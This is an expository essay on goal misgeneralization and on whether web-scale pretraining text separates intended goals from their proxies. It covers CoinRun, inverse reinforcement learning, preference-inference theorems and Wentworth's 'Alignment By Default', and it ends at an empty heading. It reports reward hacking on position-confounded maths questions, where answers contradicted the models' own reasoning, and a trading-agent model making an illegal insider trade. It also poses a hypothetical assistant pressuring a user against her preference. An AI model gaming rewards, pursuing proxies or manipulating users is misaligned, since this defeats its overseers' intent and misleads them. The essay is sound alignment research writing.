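# Whether internet-scale pretraining data separates intended goals from their proxies

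## Goals, proxies and the assumption of a fixed training distribution

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training feedback was correct. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue. A proxy is something else that correlates with that goal in the training data. If the data includes no cases where the two differ, the system can learn the proxy instead.

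The clearest demonstrations come from small video games, where researchers control every level the system plays. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn from much broader material. Before training them for particular tasks, developers train them to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text, which includes many cases where a goal and its usual proxy diverged. Whether that breadth is enough to steer a system towards the goal is an open question, and the results from games are a reason to doubt it.

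### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. A program generates the levels, so they can all differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent to play the game using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The agent received 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

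The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "move right", which matched "get the coin" perfectly in training and was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that headed for the end wall would have earned as much reward in training as one that simply moved right, so the researchers made the wall permeable to see which rule this agent followed. It reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The critic, a second component of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was on the screen made no discernible difference. The same reward signal had thus produced two different proxies in one system, with the agent's behavior tracking rightward movement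 and the critic's estimates tracking closeness to the wall.

To find out how stable the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained further agents on mixtures in which between 0 and 20 percent of the levels had a randomly placed coin. With 2 percent, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. A reader, adamShimi, commented on an earlier write-up of the project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). He took the plot to mean that 2 percent cut the failures to about a third, but he also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often.

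Those 2 percent are separating cases, in which pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy call for different behaviour. The original 100,000 levels varied widely in layout, but that variation did not separate coin from direction. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and found that mild variation in the coin's position was enough. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

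Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze, then widened the region in which the cheese could appear. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse that goes to the corner still ends up near the cheese and so loses little by following the proxy. A proxy can also persist because the cases that separate it from the goal are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that when such cases make up too small a share of training, an agent that always follows the proxy can still count as nearly optimal. The same difficulty appears in later experiments on language models.

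### Correct feedback, wrong goal

In Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view it as doing well at that goal, so the definition doesn't require the system to have an internal goal or want anything. The capability condition excludes ordinary incompetence, as when the DeepMind team turned one agent's view of its world upside down and the agent got stuck in one place.

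Specification gaming is a different fault, in which designers reward something they do not want and the system scores well by behaving badly. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent that ran past the coin scored badly by it. The training data was ambiguous because every example fitted both the goal and the proxy, so rewriting the reward would not have helped.

When the feedback comes from people, it is hard to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest this could be goal misgeneralization: if training had consisted mostly of innocent questions, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the ratings as well as "be helpful but harmless". But OpenAI had told its raters to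 put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. The same difficulty arises whenever human approval, an evaluator's judgment of what they can see, is used as a proxy for what that evaluator would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

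### The argument from a fixed distribution

Such failures can be expected to persist with more data from the same source. If two goals call for the same behaviour on every example that the source can produce, each example fits both goals equally well, so no number of them can provide evidence for one goal over the other.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the argument with a toy example in which an assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. The assistant describes each flight by its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights on these features that would explain her choices. Alice dislikes high prices (weight −1), stops (−5) and night flights (−3). In each of the two lists the assistant sees, the only non-stop flight leaves at night, and Alice takes it. Her true weights explain both choices, but so do the weights +1, −5 and +2, which describe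 someone who enjoys expensive night flights. The penalty on stops is large enough to determine both choices under either set of weights.

A thousand more lists with the same prices and times would not rule out either explanation, but one list with two non-stop flights, a cheap one during the day and an expensive one at night, would rule out one of them.

Bayes' rule puts the point in general form. Write G for the intended goal, Q for the proxy and D for the data:

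$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(Q \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid Q)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(Q)}$$

If the two goals lead to the same behaviour on everything in D, the first factor on the right equals 1 however large D grows, and training leaves the odds unchanged. For a neural network, inductive bias and chance effects, such as the random starting values, take the place of the prior odds. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in CoinRun and the maze if the inductive biases do not happen to match what the designers intended.

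The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the fixed-distribution premise, which is that added training data is more of the same kind. If so, a goal and a proxy that the data has never separated stay unseparated. The premise holds by construction in the version of CoinRun that always puts the coin at the wall, because generating more levels never moves the coin. It is much less obviously true of web text. Nobody collected that text to teach one task, and the people who wrote it had no interest in keeping any particular goal and proxy together.

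A hypothetical case in the DeepMind paper illustrates the difference. An assistant schedules Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets friends in restaurants, and it learns "book restaurants" instead of "book what Alice prefers". Her calendar from those years contains no case where the two goals would lead to different bookings. Text from 2020 onwards contains many, since people wrote about moving their dinners to video calls and why. Shah and colleagues list pretraining among the measures that often make systems more robust, but they warn that designers will find it hard to foresee every relevant kind of variety, from pandemics to world wars to the price of clean water. The argument for web text is that designers may not need to foresee the variety if other people have already written about it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take an intermediate position in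 *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many accidental correlations between reward and other features of the world, but think some could remain, such as the link between success at real-world tasks and acquiring resources.

### Pretraining and post-training

Language models learn in stages, and most of the breadth comes from the first, pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers take an immense number of examples from across the internet, filter out duplicates and some harmful content, and run them through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns to predict how text continues, and the result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. Post-training then turns the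 base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. According to the report, gains in capability since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

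This order of events complicates the case for web text. Models get feedback about which goal their developers intend mostly in post-training, and post-training data can be as one-sided as a set of levels with the coin always on the right. Any examples in the pretraining text that separate the goal from its proxies can only help indirectly, by shaping how the model interprets ambiguous feedback later.

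### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the text contains cases that separate a goal from its proxy depends only on the data, and the answer differs for each pair. If no available data separates the two, they are confounded, and the fixed-distribution argument holds however much text there is. It also matters how often separating cases appear and how much reward a model loses in them by following the proxy. Shah and colleagues built a small grid game in which an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, and the agent learned to gather shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Apples had earned points throughout training and shields had not, but the agent had met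 almost no situation in which a preference for shields lowered its score. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

Training data can distinguish a goal from its proxy without the model learning to represent them as different things, and evidence about what a model has learned is easy to misread. Earlier researchers had examined the internals of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun and found a feature that seemed to detect coins and a critic that seemed to value them. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved, the critic generally gave the coin no positive value, and no feature detected coins independently of their surroundings. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton commented that the test levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, which may account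 for part of the change.

A system can tell a goal from its proxy and still pursue the proxy. In the scheduling story, the assistant knows that Alice now prefers video calls but still tries to talk her into meeting at the restaurant. Ngo and colleagues explain that the training algorithm selects a model's goals for low training loss and for properties such as simplicity. The model does not choose them by working out what its developers meant, so they can differ from what the developers wanted.

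In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train pretrained language models on 1,266 school-level maths problems, rewritten as four-option questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was always accurate, but choosing A earned it as reliably as doing the maths. On 135 new questions with the answers shuffled, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right. After training on shuffled questions, the same model got about 67 percent right. The models had almost certainly seen multiple-choice questions with other correct options in pretraining, but this did not stop them from learning the proxy.

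Many of the wrong answers came with sound reasoning. With a second language model as judge, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's written reasoning supported the correct solution while its chosen option was wrong on 66 percent of the test questions. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the true answer, put the figure at 19 percent. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward, but size was not the whole explanation, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model dropped from 82 to 31 percent correct.

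Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled questions, which supplied the cases that separate the goal from the proxy, but late in training. Some models recovered almost fully, but others did not. Two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A about 84 percent of the time on a small set of questions from subjects that neither round of training had covered, such as biology and management.

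## What theory says about separating a goal from its proxy with varied data

The argument from a fixed distribution covers data of one kind. For varied data, the closest thing to a general theory is inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, an observer knows the environment, sees how an agent acts in it, and has to work out which reward function the agent is maximising.

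Training poses a similar problem, because it selects some goal that fits the examples. The intended goal and the proxy correspond to two reward functions, and the question is which observations would rule out the proxy.

### Why one environment is not enough

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a grid maze that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent would take the same steps from every starting square in both cases, but moving the walls distinguishes them. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which gives the observer an idea of their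 relative worth.

Ng and Russell showed that an observer can write such evidence as a set of linear inequalities:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under action a, and P_π holds the same for the actions the agent chose. The factor γ, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps acting as observed, so the condition is that no other action gives a higher expected total. Each new environment adds its own inequalities, and only reward functions that satisfy all of them remain possible. A separating case is an environment whose inequalities the intended goal satisfies and the proxy violates.

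Some ambiguity about an agent's reward remains however many environments it is observed in. A constant reward fits any behaviour, because an agent indifferent between all states could do anything. If a reward fits, it also fits after every value is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. Amin and Singh set these cases aside, since rescaled rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment and few people would study an agent with no preferences. They prove that an observer who can design the environments freely can remove the remaining ambiguity to any desired precision.

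The procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament to find the most and least rewarding ones. The agent then chooses between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which measures how rewarding the given state is. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the tolerated error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough.

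Few observers have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best inference from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes that an algorithm chose to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. After 25 random mazes it averaged 0.97, about as much as one of the smaller rewards, and seemed to have stopped falling. Amin and Singh suggest that the random mazes may have stopped providing new information.

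This is a milder version of the problem with a fixed distribution. Random variety removed most of the error, but the improvement then levelled off because additional mazes of the same sort rarely contained the layouts needed to remove the rest. Web text covers a far wider range of situations than random walls do, but nobody selected it to separate goals from their proxies, so a similar plateau is possible.

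### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward function would remain with infinite data by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every function in the group leads to the same result. For example, a designer can add reward when an agent enters a promising state and subtract the same amount when it leaves. These changes cancel out, so the best behaviour stays the same in every environment.

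Other ambiguities cause no trouble until the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B averages 0.5 per press, and so does a reward of 10 for A and −9 for B. An agent would press the button equally often under either reward, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour which one it had. If someone then rewires the button to always lead to B, a press is worth 0 under the first reward and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences differ between training and deployment, for any chosen value, some reward function fits the training behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in deployment. The proof depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads.

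Combining sources of data helps when they are ambiguous in different ways. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, which makes data from several environments more promising. Recent work supports this. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts, where feedback from only one of the layouts yields a reward function that works in both. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 proof that environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee transfer even if the reward function remains partly unknown.

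The same analysis showed that if people make more mistakes when comparing options that are close in value, their comparisons reveal more than perfect ones would. Perfect comparisons give only a ranking, but the rate of mistakes also shows how far apart the options are. This works only if the observer knows exactly how mistakes depend on value, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit the assumed pattern.

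### People who want one thing and do another

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its goal. This is reasonable when the feedback is correct, as it was in CoinRun, but it is a poor assumption for text by and about people, who forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge how long a job will take. An observer of people has to infer their goals and their errors at the same time.

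Suppose a man eats biscuits whenever they are on the table and never fetches them from the cupboard. At least three explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he errs | On the table | In the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat biscuits | Forgets those he cannot see | Eats them | Leaves them |
| To avoid biscuits | Gives in to those he can see | Eats them | Leaves them |
| To eat biscuits from the table only | Does not err | Eats them | Leaves them |

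An assistant that thought he was forgetful would remind him about the cupboard, and one that thought he was weak-willed would clear the table. Watching him in more situations does not show which is right. If he climbs up to reach biscuits in a glass jar on a high shelf, the jar may have reminded him or tempted him, or he may like biscuits from glass jars.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no behaviour is enough by itself to determine a person's reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always behaves that way. The result holds even if the observer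 knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not help. If an assistant knew only the person's behaviour, then whatever it did, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations are only a few lines of code longer than that description. In one, the person has no goals and acts from fixed habit. In another, they want exactly what they do at every moment.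 In a third, they want the opposite of everything they do and pick the worst option every time.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to record where people go wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim about length with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture. However, they prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it, because the two differ by a couple of minus signs and their programs have nearly the same length.

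Stuart Russell has questioned how much this theorem matters in practice. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, recounts Russell's example of a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell's point is that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. The post's author agrees, but argues that people reject that explanation because of what they already assume about chess players. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that people share them without having learned them from observation alone.

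In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) quotes another objection, raised by a commenter called Veedrac. Even if simplicity fails to separate two abstract descriptions of a person's behaviour, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replies that a person's preferences are an interpretation observers choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. One can accept the theorem without accepting that claim. Veedrac's objection shows that the theorem covers only evidence about behaviour, and an observer who also knew how brains work might be better able to tell the two people apart.

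### Assumptions that restore the inference

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions that would let an observer infer what a person wants from their behavior and that were weak enough to be plausible. Assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks is not enough, because someone with the opposite goals who always chose the worst action for them would behave identically and be just as consistent. The inference might work if the observer also assumes that people are close to optimal, which rules out this possibility. It might also work if the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks, and can learn the person's typical errors there and correct for them elsewhere. In experiments with simulated agents, learning the errors sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong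 ones, but the neural network that learned them was inaccurate, and the resulting losses outweighed the method's gains.

An observer can also assume in advance which kinds of error people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infers these along with the person's preferences. A few observed actions were often consistent with several sets of preferences. How much an observer can learn depends heavily on such assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the person's average losses shrink over time, the observer can in general infer only which action the person prefers in each state. If the person makes worse mistakes less often,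 according to a known formula, the observer can also bound the error in the estimated rewards.

Web text includes people's statements about what they want, what they regret and what they think others did wrong, which these observers lack. If the man with the biscuits writes "I wish I hadn't eaten those", he probably wants to avoid them. The theorem still applies, because writing a sentence is also behaviour, and on the mirror-image explanation he could be wrong about his wishes every time. The sentence counts as evidence only if people mostly mean what they write, which is a modest assumption but has exceptions. The post *Normative assumptions* points out that people lie and deceive themselves, and that a database of labelled lies would not solve the problem, because the labels would be human statements too.

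The post also describes the kind of judgment that fills the gap. Suppose a shopper offers more money for a product after hearing a high random number, a private compliment from the seller, or a compliment from the seller during a live broadcast. The change in behaviour is the same each time, but the post treats it as a bias in the case of the random number, as rational in the broadcast, and as somewhere in between for the private compliment. People often write down judgments like these, so a model trained on their text can learn roughly which behaviour they regard as a mistake. This makes many of the explanations that the theorem allows very unlikely. It does not help where the shared judgment is wrong, which is also where human approval fails as a proxy.

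### How much rare cases count

Even where text separates a goal from its proxy, the separating cases may be extremely rare. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, and one token in a billion is a separating case. Suppose also that a model of the author based on the intended goal gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.9, a model based on the proxy gives it 0.1, and the two make identical predictions everywhere else. The goal-based model then gains the following amount in total log-probability, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm):

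$$10^{13} \times 10^{-9} \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 10{,}000 \times 2.197 \approx 22{,}000 \text{ nats}$$

The gain averages about 2 billionths of a nat per token. If the text contained no cases that separate the goal from its proxy, the gain would be zero however long the text was.

An ideal Bayesian learner keeps every hypothesis and reweights it by how well it predicted the data, so its conclusion depends on the total number of separating tokens. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 9. If the odds started at 1,000 to 1 against the goal, four separating tokens would reverse them, and roughly the first 4 billion tokens would contain that many. A preference for simple hypotheses would not change the result unless it were very strong. If each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting probability, the learner still favours the goal as long as describing it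 takes fewer than about 31,700 more bits (roughly 4 kilobytes) than describing the proxy.

This assumes that the text always fits the goal, but people often pursue proxies themselves and write about it. If 60 percent of the separating tokens fit the goal and 40 percent fit the proxy, the total gain falls to about 4,400 nats. At 50 percent the gain is zero, and below that the evidence favours the proxy.

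Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, instead keeps a single set of parameters and adjusts them in small steps, each of which lowers the average error on a batch of text. If a batch has a million tokens, a separating token would appear in about one batch in a thousand, along with 999,999 tokens that give no reason to prefer the goal. A network of limited size also tends to learn whatever reduces the average error most. A pattern that appeared once in a million tokens and reduced the error as much each time would lower the average a thousand times more than learning the goal would. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result on nearly optimal agents applies here too, since a training run that allows an average error of even a millionth of a nat would allow the proxy.

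A network could still learn the distinction despite the small average. It may already represent the goal and the proxy separately because other text requires it, in which case a few examples could be enough to link them to the right predictions. But it may also learn the proxy early and keep relying on it despite rare corrections. The outcome depends on the architecture, the order of the data and what else the network has learned, none of which the calculation includes.

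The identifiability proofs have the same limitation. If a goal and a proxy fit all possible data equally well, no training method can separate them without an additional assumption or a lucky inductive bias. Proof that the data does separate them shows only that an ideal learner could find the goal. A particular network may still learn the proxy, as many of Mishra and colleagues' models did despite their pretraining.

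## The argument that web text already separates intended goals from proxies

Optimists about pretraining respond to the worry that separating cases are rare by arguing that people constantly write about the gap between what someone wanted and what they asked for, measured or paid for. They say a model cannot predict such writing well unless it learns to tell the two apart. Critics mostly accept that text teaches the distinction but doubt that later training will settle on the intended goal.

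### Goals and proxies in ordinary text

Many of the examples come from old stories. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then he cannot eat. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a father wishes for 200 pounds and receives that sum as compensation when a machine kills his son. King Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn against him, while the daughter who refused to do so stays loyal. In Lear's story, human approval differs from intent, because he rewards flattery that pleases him but would have chosen differently if he had known what his daughters felt.

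News and history also include cases where people met a target without serving its purpose. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, and officials then noticed live rats without tails. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts customers had never asked for.

Judges have to explain in writing how the words of a law or contract differ from their purpose. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the New York court refused him the property because the legislators could not have meant to reward the crime. In a 1960 case, a Swiss buyer had ordered chickens and received old stewing birds. The judge examined the negotiations, market prices and trade customs to decide what "chicken" meant in the contract,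 and ruled against the buyer.

Suppose a model is processing the Hanoi story and has reached the point where the count of tails is rising. If it represents tails and dead rats as the same thing, it will predict that the next sentence reports fewer rats. If it represents them separately, it can give a reasonable probability to a sentence about rats without tails, which will lower its prediction error on this passage and others like it.

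*Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, extends the point to everyday conversation. A promise commits the speaker, and an excuse admits that a standard applies while asking for an exception. A model that learns language at scale learns these relations too. The essay calls the result a normative prior, a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how help differs from harm.

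### Natural abstractions

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) describes how a system trained only to predict might learn human values in a usable form. He first considers a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they did, so it would contain their values, but nobody could use those values as a training target without knowing which parts of the simulation corresponded to them. He calls this missing specification the embedding.

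A molecular simulation of a forest would contain trees in the same unhelpful way. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often have simple embeddings of trees, such as one neuron or one direction in the space of their activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input). Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's cells make no detectable difference to a distant observer, because the random motion of the air masks their influence. A system with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so networks of many designs learn similar summaries.

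Wentworth treated values as a property of people, roughly as a branching pattern is a property of trees. On this basis, he gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. His main doubt was whether properties of natural abstractions can be treated this way.

He later wrote that almost everyone he had discussed the post with had missed a distinction. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more across cultures than the idea of a tree does. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because it needs only that values are short to describe for a system that already has the concepts they refer to. But the 70 percent then depends less on the track record of networks that recognise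 trees.

### The window for feedback

Even a perfect embedding of human values doesn't affect a system's behavior until later training makes the system act on it. Developers would train the system on data about what people want, and Wentworth grants that any such data is a proxy, because it records the output of some collection process, such as a panel of raters. A system that fitted the data closely enough would learn to satisfy the raters.

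Wentworth's hope depends on the feedback data being poor. If the data is noisy enough to fit both human values and the process that collected it, a system that already has a simple embedding of values can score well by using that embedding, and may never discover that modelling the raters would score slightly better. The feedback must therefore be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how it was collected, and he warns that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

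Some invented numbers make the window easier to see. Suppose that 20 bits of description are enough to pick out human values among the pretrained model's concepts, while describing how the raters really judge takes 120 bits. As in the calculation for rare cases, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. One rating in a hundred separates the two hypotheses, and on those ratings the hypothesis about the raters gives the observed judgment a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten, while the hypothesis about values gives the opposite judgment 0.9. The average evidence from each separating rating is then

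$$0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 2.5\ \text{bits}$$

in favour of the raters. Human values start 100 bits ahead, so an ideal learner would favour them until it had seen about 40 separating ratings, or roughly 4,000 ratings in all. If noise reduced the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the lead would last for about 85,000 ratings. But the same noise would make it slower to pick out human values from the model's other concepts in the first place, so it would delay both ends of the window. The width depends more on how much harder the raters are to describe and how rarely they depart from what people want.

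Wentworth expects most objectives that developers choose to fall outside the window, because even a little data would distinguish the proxy from real values. Developers try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to work, which improves the odds but also selects for systems that only appear to work. He considers this the most likely failure. Given a simple embedding of values, he put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent. Multiplying by his 70 percent estimate for that condition gives 7 to 14 percent. He estimated about 10 percent for the whole path in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

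### What people say about their values

A commenter on the post pointed out that, besides any concept of human values, a very good predictor would have concepts of what people say about their values, probably a separate one for each group of people. Feedback made of human statements would match one of these concepts better than it matched the values themselves.

In the example above, a model that already represents how people like the raters talk might need only 25 bits to describe their judgments, which would shrink the lead of human values from 100 bits to 5. Two separating ratings would then reverse that lead, and would appear within about 200 ratings.

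Wentworth largely agreed. He replied that this was why he expected the path to fail even if natural abstractions exist, and that it was basically the reason for his 10 to 20 percent estimate. The commenter also suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that training would settle on the values instead, but did not expect this to work.

Web text also covers the training process, including papers about rating schemes, guidelines for raters and long discussions of how reward functions go wrong. A model has to represent these things to predict that text. Broad pretraining data therefore teaches a model the proxies as well as the intended goal, and it can make both easier to adopt. Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to make a system report what it believes, starts from the related worry that training will produce a system that simulates its evaluator instead.

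In a review of *Alignment By Default*, the researcher Steven Byrnes separated two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection, and Byrnes doubted that he could recognise this even from ten examples. The second is whatever people mean by the phrase. A model trained on language will certainly represent this second meaning, but Byrnes called it a mess of contradictions. He thought a system that maximised human values as the average YouTube video uses the words would put on displays of virtue and do little good. He considered even a 10 percent chance of alignment by default much too high.

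Another reviewer, Vanessa Kosoy, was more favourable. She set aside what happens by default and treated the proposal as a technique that developers could use deliberately. If values are simpler to express in the features a model learns from unlabelled data than in the raw data, developers need less feedback to teach them. But they always need some, and someone still has to supply a model of how the feedback relates to what people want, which can still be wrong.

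### Later versions of the argument

Wentworth wrote before chatbots were in wide use, and later optimists could point to systems that follow instructions. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that much of the older work on AI risk assumed nobody could convey what they meant to a computer, and that language models have overturned this assumption. This criticism fits some older arguments better than others. As the Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges, the machine in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about turning everything into paperclips might understand human values perfectly well and be indifferent to them.

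A different optimistic argument concerns the order in which a model learns things. A model is most likely to acquire a bad goal if it begins to pursue goals before it understands the intended one, since only proxies are available at that point. Pretraining seems to avoid this because it scores each predicted word separately. It doesn't reward giving up accuracy now for a later benefit, so it does little to encourage long-term goals. Meanwhile, the model learns what it means to follow directions and respect ethical limits. When fine-tuning begins, the model already represents the intended goal, and adjusting it to act on that goal should be easier than building a separate proxy.

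This works only if fine-tuning includes cases where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and the training that taught Mishra and colleagues' models to choose option A had none. When the feedback consists of human judgments, human approval is an obvious candidate for a proxy that fits a diverse set of training tasks perfectly, though defenders of the argument find such a proxy hard to imagine. Early understanding of the intended goal also helps a model with a different goal, because the model needs to know what its developers want to behave as if it shared their goal. Web text is also full of people pursuing goals, so pretraining may teach more about goal-directed behaviour than the argument allows.

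agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* (2025), relies more on observation. He argues that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining and that later training quickly moves them towards the good, because the models he sees mostly follow their developers' intentions as they become more capable. As evidence he cites an experiment in which a language model acted as a trading agent and received a tip about a merger. Its colleagues put it under pressure, and it made the illegal trade. System prompts that strongly discouraged or encouraged such behaviour brought the rate close to 0 or 100 percent, which agarriga takes as a sign that the model had been trying to do what its managers wanted. The result fits his reading, but it also fits a model that adopts whichever standard the prompt makes most prominent.

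The Cosmos Institute essay describes post-training as selection. It argues that a pretrained model has already learned what helpful behaviour looks like, and that post-training makes this behaviour the default. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reports experiments on altered training text, also disputes the common assumption that pretraining produces a capable but neutral model.

### Predicting a character and sharing its aims

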